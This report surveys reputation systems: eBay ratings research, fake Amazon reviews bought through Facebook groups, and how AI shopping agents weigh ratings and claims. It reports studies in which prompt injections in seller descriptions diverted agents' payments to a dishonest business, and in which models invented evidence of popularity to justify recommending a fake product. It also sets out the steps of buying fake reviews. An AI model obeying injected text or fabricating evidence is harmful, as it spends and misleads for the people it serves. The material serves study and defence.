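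Some of those targets may have done little to deserve it. Under one of Wu and Silva's rules, an observer that sees no apples left nearby lowers its opinion of every agent in view, including any that arrived after the others had eaten everything. Under another, firing the beam at an agent with a negative reputation carries no penalty. An agent could therefore get a negative reputation because of where it stood, and others could then remove it without harming their own reputations. When agents shared opinions only with those nearby, the group kept most of the gain in sustainability, and the harvest was shared about as equally as it had been without any reputation system.

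## Seller ratings on eBay

The software agents in those experiments played short games for points, whereas strangers on eBay, an online marketplace, trade with real money. eBay has run a public reputation system since February 1996. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) reports that 84 million people bought or sold $60 billion in goods there in 2007. Buyers and sellers supplied the ratings and simple software added them up, so eBay shows what a shared record can do at scale and which of its faults predate AI.

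On eBay the buyer pays first. The seller is then in the donor's position, because describing and shipping the goods honestly takes effort and the reward comes from later buyers who see the record. Observers don't need to recognise a justified refusal, as they do in the theory, because a buyer who avoids a suspect seller is only protecting their own money and nobody rates them lower for it. But the models assume that witnesses record what they see without effort, while on eBay a buyer has to take the trouble to report, and the benefit goes to other people.

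### How the ratings worked

After a sale, each side could rate the other positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) and add a one-line comment. A seller's score was the number of different people who had given positive ratings minus the number who had given negative ones, and it appeared on every item the seller listed. A new user began at zero, with a sunglasses icon beside their name for the first 30 days. eBay changed the rules repeatedly, mostly after complaints about unfair ratings.

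| Year | New rule |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Any user can rate any other, whether or not they have traded |
| 2000 | Only the buyer and seller in a completed sale can rate each other |
| 2003 | eBay shows the percentage of positive ratings beside the score |
| 2004 | The two sides can agree to withdraw their ratings |
| 2007 | Buyers can also give anonymous ratings of one to five stars |
| 2008 | Sellers can give buyers a positive rating or none |

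### What a good name was worth

Established sellers might earn more because of their reputations, or because they have better goods and write better listings. To separate these explanations, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, had one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author, sold vintage postcards and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He made up 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his own name and the other to one of seven new identities. Both lots came with the same service and much the same description.

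Swanson sold 63% of the lots under his own name and 56% under the new ones. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more when he sold under his own name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to almost 19%. Loyalty may also explain some of the gap, since 23 of the 137 people who bid under his own name had rated him before, compared with 13 of the 121 who bid under the new names.

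In a second test, the researchers bought lots from three of the new identities, left each one or two negative ratings, and then offered 35 more matched pairs for sale. Surprisingly, the sellers with negative ratings sold almost as many lots as the others (14 versus 16), and prices showed no clear difference. The sample is small, but buyers had reason to care about the negative ratings. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no blemish got a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for those with exactly one blemish.

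Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score, which a single negative rating barely changes, and never clicked through to the details. In support, they cite a finding that the percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay displayed it in 2003, although the information was already public.

Genuine complaints seem to have done much more damage. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed individual sellers over time and found that weekly sales growth fell from 5% to -8% after a first negative rating. After ten weeks at those rates, sales would be at 43% of their original level instead of 163%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and hurt sales much less.

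Some of that fall may have causes other than buyers reading the record. The ratings were not randomly assigned, and a seller who is losing interest may both list fewer items and serve customers worse. Later negative ratings also arrived faster, which fits this explanation, because a seller with less reputation to protect has less reason to make an effort. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers got more negative ratings than usual just before they left the market. The theory predicts similar behavior from a player who knows which round is the last.

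### Why unhappy buyers kept quiet

About 99% of the ratings on eBay were positive, partly because until 2008 a seller could answer a buyer's bad rating by giving the buyer one too. Bolton and colleagues looked for signs of this retaliation in 700,000 sales from 2006 and 2007. About 70% of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently whether to rate, both would have done so in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. The two ratings matched far more closely when the seller rated second than when the buyer did.

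The timing of ratings is stronger evidence of retaliation. When both sides were unhappy, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Half of the sellers who returned a negative rating did so within about 18 hours. A buyer who gave an open negative rating had a 47% chance of getting one back. The chance was 0.4% for buyers who gave an open positive rating but also gave the lowest star rating, which the seller could not trace to them.

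Retaliation showed up in less than 1.2% of the sales that both sides rated. That low figure is misleading, because buyers who kept quiet for fear of retaliation gave sellers nothing to retaliate against. Many buyers also sold things on eBay, and a negative rating they received as buyers counted against them as sellers. Others cared about their record. An honest complaint brought the buyer nothing except the satisfaction of making it.

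Some buyers went further and gave false praise. About 15% of those who privately gave a seller an average of one star rated the same seller positively in public, as did 30% of those who gave an average of two stars.

Traders could also retaliate to get a complaint removed from their record. Once both sides had a bad rating, both had a reason to agree to withdraw them. *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets*, by Bolton, Breuer and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which this kind of gaming decreased when one side could withdraw a rating without the other's agreement. eBay later dropped mutual withdrawal.

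### How much the silence hid

In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) tried to work out what buyers who left no rating thought, using data on 51,062 rare coin auctions from 2002. In about 30,000 of these, the seller rated first and praised the buyer. Satisfied buyers had good reason to return the praise, yet 34% of the buyers in this group never rated the seller, and only 0.4% complained. Some of the silent buyers were dissatisfied, and others didn't bother to rate. To separate the two, the researchers sorted all the auctions into 25 patterns by who rated, in what order, and what ratings they gave. They then calculated which mix of private opinions and reporting habits best fit the data.

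They estimated that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied. That implies about 10,800 dissatisfied buyers, but buyers left only 354 neutral or negative ratings, roughly one for every thirty who were dissatisfied. Because that total is close to the estimated number of very dissatisfied buyers, about 360, the ratings may have captured much of the outright cheating but almost none of the carelessness.

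These estimates depend on raters being honest. The buyers who praised sellers in public but gave them one star in private were not, so dissatisfaction may have been higher than estimated.

In the donation game, a 3% chance of recognising a defector is enough to sustain cooperation only if a favour is worth more than 30 times as much to the recipient as what the giver gives up. eBay's record also misses 97% of bad sales, but it adds ratings up instead of keeping only the latest, so persistent offenders eventually get caught, though most occasional ones don't. If each bad sale has a 3.3% chance of drawing a complaint, a seller who disappoints 50 buyers has an 81% chance of receiving at least one.

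*Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) makes the optimistic case more carefully. In its model, fitted to eBay data, buyers who allow for the bias can tell good sellers from bad with more than 95% accuracy after 25 sales. A full-time dealer reaches 25 sales quickly, but someone selling off old belongings takes much longer, and a dishonest seller can avoid being identified this accurately by changing names before the 25th sale.

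Missing ratings also harm sellers who did nothing wrong. Nosko and Tadelis argue in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* that buyers may judge eBay as a whole by a single purchase. *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (Digitopoly, 2014) explains that a disappointed buyer may stop using eBay without rating the seller. Honest sellers then lose a potential customer, and the seller at fault gets no bad rating for the sale.

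### Taking away the seller's weapon

eBay had two ways to stop retaliation without discarding its old scores. It could hide both ratings until each side had given one, or it could add a second rating that only buyers gave. Bolton and colleagues tried both on 192 students, who bid in simulated auctions over 60 rounds. After each auction the seller chose what quality to deliver, from nothing to 100%.

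Under the existing rules, traders achieved 47% of the possible gains. Adding a private star rating raised this by 27%. Hiding the ratings raised it by 16%, though that increase could be due to chance. Under either new system, a seller with a score of 10 had about an 80% chance of delivering high quality, compared with 50% under the existing rules.

Hiding the ratings also made people rate less often, because the reciprocity that suppressed complaints was also part of why people rated at all: they partly rate others in order to be rated in return. Buyers rated 68% of the time instead of 80%, and sellers 34% instead of 60%. There is some evidence of this effect in real markets. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rate, sellers reported getting ratings for about 41% of sales, a little over half the usual rate on eBay.

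eBay chose the star ratings and introduced them in 2007. A year later it also stopped sellers from giving buyers anything but a positive rating. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, used this sequence to measure whether sellers changed their behaviour. Normally, better reporting and better conduct are hard to tell apart, since both change the ratings. But star ratings were anonymous before and after the 2008 change, so buyers had no new reason to be more or less honest in them. If they rose, sellers had probably improved.

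Sellers' average rating rose from 4.71 to 4.76 stars. Scores were so close together that an increase of this size would have moved a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers who had been below the median gained 0.09 stars and those above it gained 0.03. Sellers did not leave the site any faster than before, so the improvement seems to have come from the same people behaving better. Most of the problems buyers complained about were easy to fix. In a sample of 470 negative comments, for example, 43% mentioned poor communication.

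No comparable market kept the old rules, so something other than the change might have raised the scores. One obvious possibility is rating inflation, in which scores rise gradually while conduct stays the same. Klein and colleagues found almost no upward trend in the year before the change and a rapid rise straight after it, which is evidence against gradual inflation. Saeedi also found that the quality of the marketplace improved after the change.

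High scores can mislead buyers even if sellers deserve them. By June 2009, nine in ten sellers with a star rating had an average between 4.53 and 4.95. A buyer who chose a seller rated 4.5 out of 5, thinking that was an excellent score, would be choosing one of the lowest-rated sellers on the site.

The 2008 rule also stopped sellers from using ratings to warn one another about buyers who failed to pay or made false complaints. eBay could accept this loss because the seller usually holds the goods until the money arrives. The same rule would do more harm on a site where both sides take a serious risk.

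### New names and the burden on newcomers

None of these changes stopped a seller from abandoning a bad record and registering again with a score of zero. In an earlier version of their study, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) suggested that sellers with worse records were more likely to leave and might return under another identity. In Klein and colleagues' data, 33% of sellers with below-median ratings had left by May 2009, compared with 18% of the rest. The study did not follow new accounts, so the number who returned under new names is unknown.

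Friedman and Resnick studied how this affects everybody else in a 2001 paper on what they called cheap pseudonyms. As Resnick and colleagues summarise it, if sellers can easily start again under a new name, buyers have to put anyone without a record at a disadvantage, because otherwise sellers could escape a bad reputation by changing names.

Suppose a seller makes one sale a week. The goods cost the seller $10 and an established seller can sell them for $15, so an honest sale earns $5. A seller who cheats takes the $15 and ships nothing.

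1. If names are permanent, cheating brings in an extra $10 once and then loses $5 every week, because nobody buys from the cheat again. After two more weeks the gain is gone.
2. If names are free and buyers trust newcomers, the cheat uses a new name every week and earns $15 a week, three times as much as an honest seller.
3. To remove this advantage, buyers must pay newcomers no more than $5 for their first sale. A cheat with a new name every week then earns $5 a week, the same as an established honest seller. Behaving well for a while before cheating brings in no more, since the loss on the first sale cancels the later gain.

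Honest newcomers pay for this deterrent. A newcomer who sells $10 worth of goods for $5 ends up $10 worse off than an established seller, the same amount a cheat gains by cheating once. A thousand honest newcomers would together give up $10,000, even if the deterrent works and nobody commits fraud. The money goes to buyers through lower prices, so it isn't wasted, but a newcomer who can't afford the first loss may never start selling.

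The deterrent is also hard to sustain. If all newcomers are honest, their goods are a bargain at $5, so buyers will bid more and cheating becomes profitable again. Either some cheats remain and justify the distrust, or the platform has to impose the cost itself, for instance by charging $10 to open an account.

Newcomers in the example must accept two thirds less than the normal price, but the postcard experiment found a discount of only about 8%. On these figures, distrust of newcomers was much too weak to keep cheats out of eBay by itself. Resnick and colleagues agree, noting that buyers' inattention should have made cheating profitable. They guess that the time and skill needed to become a seller put off many dishonest people, and that those with the skill could make more money elsewhere.

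In Nowak and Sigmund's model, players did better by giving strangers the benefit of the doubt, but no player could change names. On a site where users can freely change their names, trusting strangers rewards people who do so to hide their history.

Tying each account to a verified person would remove the need to distrust newcomers. It would also prevent sellers from starting again with a new account when a mistake or a malicious buyer has damaged their record. Making records harder for cheats to escape would therefore make it more important that the records are accurate and that people can correct them.

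### What an AI record-keeper could repair

Some of eBay's losses occurred because nobody used the available evidence. Buyers overlooked an early negative rating, even though trouble on the next sale was more than three times as likely after one. Software that reads every comment would not miss it, and could weigh one complaint in ten sales differently from one in two thousand. It could also correct for disappointed people's tendency to stay quiet.

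Unrated sales give information about a seller. Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales and have no complaints, but one has 70 positive ratings and the other has 40. eBay shows both as 100% positive. If satisfied buyers leave a rating about 70% of the time, the second seller probably satisfied fewer than 60 customers. Dellarocas and Wood therefore wanted eBay to publish each seller's number of unrated sales.

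Nosko and Tadelis built a similar measure, the effective percentage positive, which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of their sales. As Chicago Booth describes, they changed eBay's search ranking so that some buyers saw more sellers who did well on this measure, without showing buyers the measure itself. Those buyers were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again than a control group. The measure requires only counting, but the experiment is direct evidence that a platform can infer quality from missing ratings and that doing so benefits buyers.

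An AI system could add evidence that ratings never captured, such as the tone of messages between buyer and seller, delivery records, refunds and whether customers come back. This evidence would reveal many of the problems on eBay. In 38% of the 470 negative comments, the buyer said that the item never arrived, which a delivery record can confirm, and poor communication is visible in the messages. It is harder to detect that a coin was in worse condition than described, unless the buyer mentions it to somebody.

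Even if this measure predicts quality well while nobody knows about it, it may predict badly a year after its launch, because people behave differently once they know what the system measures. If the tone of messages affects a seller's rank, sellers will write pleasant messages and settle arguments by telephone. If silence counts against them, they will press every customer for praise, and some sellers will pay for it. Buyers will also be able to threaten sellers with an angry message, which will do the damage that a negative rating used to do.

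Buyers' weak incentive to report is a deeper problem, because reporting a bad sale takes effort and helps only strangers. Software can make reporting easier, or replace reports where it has other evidence, but when only the buyer knows what happened, the record still depends on the buyer's willingness to report it. eBay made its biggest documented improvement by changing its rules to remove a reason for buyers to keep quiet, which required no new technology.

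Newcomers also remain hard to rate because they have no past conduct for any system to judge. AI could make it harder for banned sellers to return under new names by recognising their photographs or writing style. But each false match would give an honest newcomer somebody else's record, and the newcomer might never find out why nobody buys from them.

Such errors are harder to find in a hidden ranking, because sellers can't reply to a score that only the platform sees, as they can to a negative rating. Outsiders may not be able to check the score either. Bolton and colleagues report that eBay let them publish everything except the figures on how star ratings affected which sellers made sales.

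## Fake reviews and AI shopping agents

Most eBay ratings came from real customers, and their main flaw was that unhappy buyers did not report bad experiences. Sellers can also pay customers for praise, which raises a rating without improving the product. This trade was well organised before language models could write reviews. Generated text now makes part of the fraud cheaper, and sellers can also try to deceive software that shops for people.

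### How a seller buys a review

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020 they found about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews per day. These figures count some people more than once, because many belong to several groups. A typical purchase goes like this:

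1. The seller posts a photo of the product with a phrase such as "need reviews" and the promise of a PayPal refund.
2. A group member replies in a private message. Sellers want people in the United States whose Amazon accounts already have a history of reviews.
3. The seller sends search keywords instead of a link, to avoid detection by Amazon, and the member finds the product by its title or photo.
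4. The member pays the full price, so the review will carry Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label.
5. About ten days later, the member posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos.
6. The seller refunds the price and usually covers the tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of products the seller adds a commission, which averages $6.24.

eBay's rule that only the two sides of a sale can rate each other would not stop this fraud, because the sale is real and only the opinion is false. It does make the fraud more expensive, since the seller gives away a product for every review.

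### What the purchases achieved

Research assistants picked posts from the groups, identified the products on Amazon and tracked about 1,500 of them, along with 2,714 competing products. Few of the 1,500 were new products without a reputation. They averaged 4.4 stars, half had at least 45 reviews, and only 94 sought fake reviews in their first month on sale.

In the first two weeks of a campaign, the average new rating rose by 0.11 stars and the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The gain in ratings disappeared within two to four weeks, but products kept most of their gain in search ranking for at least two months after the campaign ended.

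Sellers often cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so the reviews may not explain all of the increase in sales. To separate these causes, He and colleagues used a purge in March 2020, when Amazon deleted reviews much faster than usual. Sellers of 74 products had begun buying reviews around that time and got little for their money. The researchers compared these products with 1,307 others whose sellers had bought reviews at other times.

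Amazon gives its best-selling product rank 1, so a lower number is better. The unlucky products' rank numbers rose by about 22%, because sellers tend to buy reviews when sales are already falling. The other products' numbers fell by about 16%, which left them 31% lower than they would have been without the fake reviews. (The 2021 draft gives 45.5%, but its estimate of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to 31%.) The purge coincided with the start of the pandemic, which could have affected the two groups differently. But the difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with the purge dated four weeks earlier or later.

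Buyers' later complaints are evidence against some theorists' argument that fake reviews might be as harmless as advertising if good new products used them to get noticed. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and average ratings fell below their level before the campaign. Products on sale for less than 60 days did worst, and two months later more than a fifth of their ratings were one star. Some buyers may have been disappointed only because the fake reviews had raised their expectations, but they had still paid for something worse than they expected.

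### How well platforms catch fake reviews

Amazon deleted 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers had bought fake ones, compared with 23% for competing products. It seems to have chosen fairly well, since the deleted reviews had higher ratings and more photos than those it kept. But half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, while half of the fake review campaigns lasted six days or less. Amazon also did not lower these products' search positions when it deleted their reviews. A seller could therefore profit from reviews that Amazon later identified as fake.

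The "Verified Purchase" label appeared on 98% of the deleted reviews and 96% of the others, so it did not help to tell them apart. Deletions during the purge were concentrated on particular reviewers, which suggests that Amazon relied on account behavior.

Platforms tend to emphasize their efforts against fake reviews. Trustpilot, a site where people review companies, reports substantial work to find and remove them, according to *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026). But a platform's count of removed reviews leaves out those it missed. In their study of Amazon, He and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting with products whose sellers were known to be buying reviews. But they still could not see reviews that Amazon blocked before publication or tell which of the reviews that remained were fake, so Amazon's true detection rate is unknown.

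### What generated text changes

At $1 per million tokens (word fragments), a 100-token review written by a language model costs a hundredth of a cent. On Amazon, using a model saves the paid reviewer some typing, but the seller still has to give away a product and find someone with a convincing account. The saving matters more on sites that accept reviews without proof of purchase, where writing was a larger part of the work.

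*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* uses this difference to look for generated text on Trustpilot, which has both verified and unverified reviews. It compares the two kinds before and after AI companies unexpectedly cut prices or released new models. If only the unverified reviews change, generated text is a likely cause. This avoids having to judge individual reviews, which is useful because the evidence is mixed on whether writing style can reveal generated ones.

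Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked people to tell real product reviews from generated ones. They were right 50.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Language models did no better, and some did worse. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to believe fake negative ones, which helps anyone trying to damage a competitor's reputation. The models classified most reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length.

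A detector this inaccurate would do more harm than good. A 2023 study for the UK government estimated that at least one in ten reviews on large shopping sites is fake. If exactly one in ten is fake and a detector is right 50.8% of the time about both real and fake reviews, 10.3% of the reviews it flags will be fake, barely more than in a random sample. A platform that deleted every flagged review would lose 49% of its honest reviews and keep almost half of the fake ones.

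Detectors trained to identify generated reviews can do better. Meng and colleagues cite one that performed well, but they also cite research in which detectors failed when the model that wrote the text was unknown. A fraudster can try to evade detection by switching to a new model or asking for a few spelling mistakes. Newer language models may be better at detection than those in the 2025 experiment, but they are probably also better at writing fake reviews.

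Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy proof of purchase. This would not catch reviewers in the Facebook groups, because they really did buy the products. Proof of purchase does set a minimum price for a fake review, and the products in those groups cost $33 on average. The seller gets part of that back from Amazon through the sale, so the seller's actual cost is the goods, the fees and any commission.

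### What US law forbids

In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, which bans buying or selling fake reviews and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. The Facebook refunds are therefore illegal even if the reviewer likes the product. Certain company insiders must disclose their connection when they write a review, and a company may not present a review site it controls as independent.

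The rule also covers suppressing bad reviews and using fake follower counts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced*. The FTC left out review hijacking, in which a seller moves one product's reviews to a different product.

At the end of 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to nearly a dozen companies, according to the law firm Benesch. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives the recipient five business days to name the person responsible and explain how the company will comply. Each continued violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. In May 2026, National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) described the period as an "age of enforcement".

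A penalty that large could deter sellers even if the FTC rarely caught anyone. If a fake review earns a seller an extra $50 in profit, a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the maximum is enough to make the review unprofitable on average. But a dozen letters are very few compared with the thousands of requests sellers posted in Facebook groups every day in 2020. The threat is also weaker for a seller who is outside the FTC's reach or can close one account and open another.

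### How AI agents use ratings

About 23% of consumers made a purchase with help from AI in December 2025, according to a survey cited in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). Some AI shopping tools only give advice, while others choose the product and place the order.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to test what such agents respond to. Each agent saw a page of eight similar products, such as staplers or toothpaste, and had to buy one for a typical customer. The researchers ran about 500 trials per product category and model. In each trial they shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and badges, so any consistent difference in the agent's choices must come from those changes.

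The table shows what would happen to a product that an agent otherwise chooses 10% of the time. The second and third rows are calculated from the study's published estimates.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.6% |
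| Gets the shop's "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Agents like these would make fake reviews very profitable. A typical product in the Facebook groups has 45 reviews and an average of 4.4 stars. If the shop displays a simple average, nine fake five-star reviews raise it to 4.5. On the estimates above, the higher rating and the nine extra reviews would increase the product's share of sales from 10% to between 16% and 23%, depending on the model. An agent that checked the dates of reviews might notice nine perfect ratings in a week, but the agents in this experiment saw only averages and totals.

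The models did not use ratings consistently, however. When one of eight otherwise identical products was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 chose a lower-rated one about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%. Position on the page probably explains many of these mistakes, since GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and similar biases appeared when they received a plain list.

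A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, extends the work to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. It again reports that agents prefer products with higher ratings and more reviews, and that the effect of position varies by model.

### Whether false claims fool them

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. Some of the simulated restaurants and building contractors lied in their descriptions. The lies included fake awards, a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers with an invented quotation, and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, which are text disguised as instructions to the agent reading it.

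Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although a strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

All of the models, including those that resisted lies, tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones. In some tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. An agent that stops at the first acceptable offer makes little use of its ability to compare reputations. The market had no ratings that built up over time, so the experiment tested whether agents believe what an unfamiliar business says about itself.

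Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of such claims in money. They showed an agent two closely matched products and added one unverified sentence to the description of one, such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers". They then raised the price of that product until the agent chose it only half the time. The full audit covered seven models and 113,472 trials.

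At equal prices, the agents chose the product with the added claim at least 95% of the time in six of the test conditions. Even a sensible shopper might use a weak claim to choose between two otherwise identical products, so the price test helps separate weak effects from strong ones. In those six conditions, the added sentence was worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the price. On a $100 pair of headphones, the most effective claim would let a seller charge about $21 more without losing its advantage.

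This is consistent with the good results for some models in Microsoft's market. The businesses there differed in products and prices, so agents had better reasons to choose one over another. False claims are likely to matter most when products are hard to tell apart, which is also when people rely most on reviews.

The problem persists in newer models. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and found that claims about authority or popularity made their shopping choices less reliable. In a separate task judging academic papers, changing the order of the options lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one percentage point. Adding a prestigious affiliation lowered it by up to 32.5%.

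Agents that search the web can also pick up false praise from other sites. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) replaced the real products recommended on web pages with invented ones. With one altered page among the search results, the 12 models they tested recommended the fake product up to 27% of the time. When they altered the top three pages, the rate reached 73.8%. Reasoning did not protect the models, which often made up evidence of popularity to justify the recommendation.

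Reviews that repeat general praise without giving any facts about a product can push it up an agent's ranking. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) describes a promising defence, which groups together reviews that make the same factual claim so that repetition adds little. It does not try to identify which reviews are fake. If a hundred generated reviews called a kettle wonderful, they would have little influence. If they all said that it boils in two minutes, they would count as roughly one claim, though that claim could still be false.

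### Whether many agents make the same mistake

A fake review that fools one agent is likely to fool others that run on the same model. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) summarizes early evidence that agents' choices vary less than people's. In the mock shop, no agent bought certain brands of stapler.

A dishonest seller can also privately test product descriptions on a model that many buyers use, then show every buyer a version that fools it. If each version has an independent 10% chance of fooling the model, a seller who tests 20 versions has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. Allouah and colleagues tested an honest form of this by giving a second AI the sales figures and asking it to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. A single rewrite significantly increased sales in a quarter of the cases, in one of them by almost 24 percentage points.

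Using different models gives some protection, but perhaps not much. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. But *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same haulage company. In its simulation, 50 agents each had to hire one of 20 companies every day for 30 days, using prices, capacities and customer ratings. On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 agents chose the same company. Mixing models from the three developers did not clearly reduce this concentration.

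The favourite in that market was cheap and reliable, so the agents had good reason to choose it, but it could not serve them all. It turned customers away and raised its prices, and in one typical run its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12% within a month. The rejected customers tried companies with few or no reviews. One excellent company started with a rating of 0.25 out of 1, based on four reviews. It then carried 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84, close to its true reliability of 0.90.

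The most effective remedy was to show how much capacity each company had left. This cut concentration by about a third and doubled the average benefit to customers. Replacing the ratings with each company's true reliability had no detectable effect on concentration, but this test was limited because reliability affected only the reviews in the simulation, and an unreliable company delivered as well as any other.

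Ezaki and colleagues assumed honest reviews, so their market does not show what happens when the favourite seller has paid for fake ones. The limit on capacity would still send some customers to honest competitors, giving them a chance to earn reviews. A seller of software or e-books never runs out of stock, so it could keep every misled agent as a customer until enough complaints appeared in its ratings.

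## An open reputation registry for AI agents

Amazon and eBay control their own records, so they can delete a fake review or ban a seller. An AI agent that hires another company's agent may have no such platform. ERC-8004 is a public standard that lets anyone register an AI agent and lets others record feedback on it. The records are on blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain together and no single party can rewrite. The standard has been live on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, since 29 January 2026.

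### What the standard records and what it leaves to others

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing what it does and how to reach it. A reputation registry holds feedback. A validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who reruns the job, but it was not yet in use in May 2026.

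Each feedback record contains the agent's number, the reviewer's address, a numerical value and up to two tags that name what the value measures, such as uptime or revenue. The reviewer can also link to a longer file with proof of payment. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes this format as intentionally flexible. Anybody can rate an agent except its owner and the people authorised to run it. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible.

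The standard's designers left outside services to decide how to turn feedback into a trustworthy score and which reviewers to believe. An older draft on Ethereum's standards site required agents to authorise their reviewers and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but the version now in use has neither rule. According to the older draft, even authorisation would only partly prevent fake feedback, and other developers were expected to build systems for judging reviewers.

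The registry therefore shares evidence about agents and leaves readers to judge it themselves. Two companies can draw different conclusions from the same feedback, so one company's misjudgement doesn't necessarily spread to others. However, false feedback can mislead everyone who reads it.

The main threat is a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many. A blockchain identity is just an address, which anyone can create for free and use for a small fee. In the laboratory groups of agents that resisted false gossip, only an agent's actual partner could report on it, but ERC-8004 has no such limit.

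### Who has registered

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
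| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% have no link to a description. On BNB Smart Chain, most have a valid file but few declare a service. About 49,000 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, share one description of a trading agent. Even the low figures in the second row may overstate how many agents offer a working service, because declaring a service does not prove that it works.

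Some of this is harmless. A company may reserve identities before it needs them, or register agents for its customers. One account, linked to a platform called Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses.

OB-David made a separate count for Ethereum in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* and found that 95% of agents had no reviewer by 9 June 2026, and that agents rarely rated one another. A reader replied that agents may do much of their work and evaluation off the blockchain. This could explain the missing feedback, but an agent that consults the registry still finds no reviews for most agents.

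Registrations have continued to grow, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that they had passed 550,000 by October 2026. That total does not show whether the share of working agents has also grown.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

The registry currently meets none of the four conditions that Xiong and colleagues say an average of an agent's ratings must meet to be trustworthy. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few false ratings must not be able to move the average by an arbitrary amount, each rating must come from a real transaction, and manipulating the average must cost more than it can earn.

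Reviewers don't use a common scale. They enter percentages, yes-or-no answers, star ratings and dollars of revenue in the same value field. Selecting a single tag doesn't solve the problem. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers score out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent that received 5 out of 5 from one reviewer and 95 out of 100 from another would average 50.

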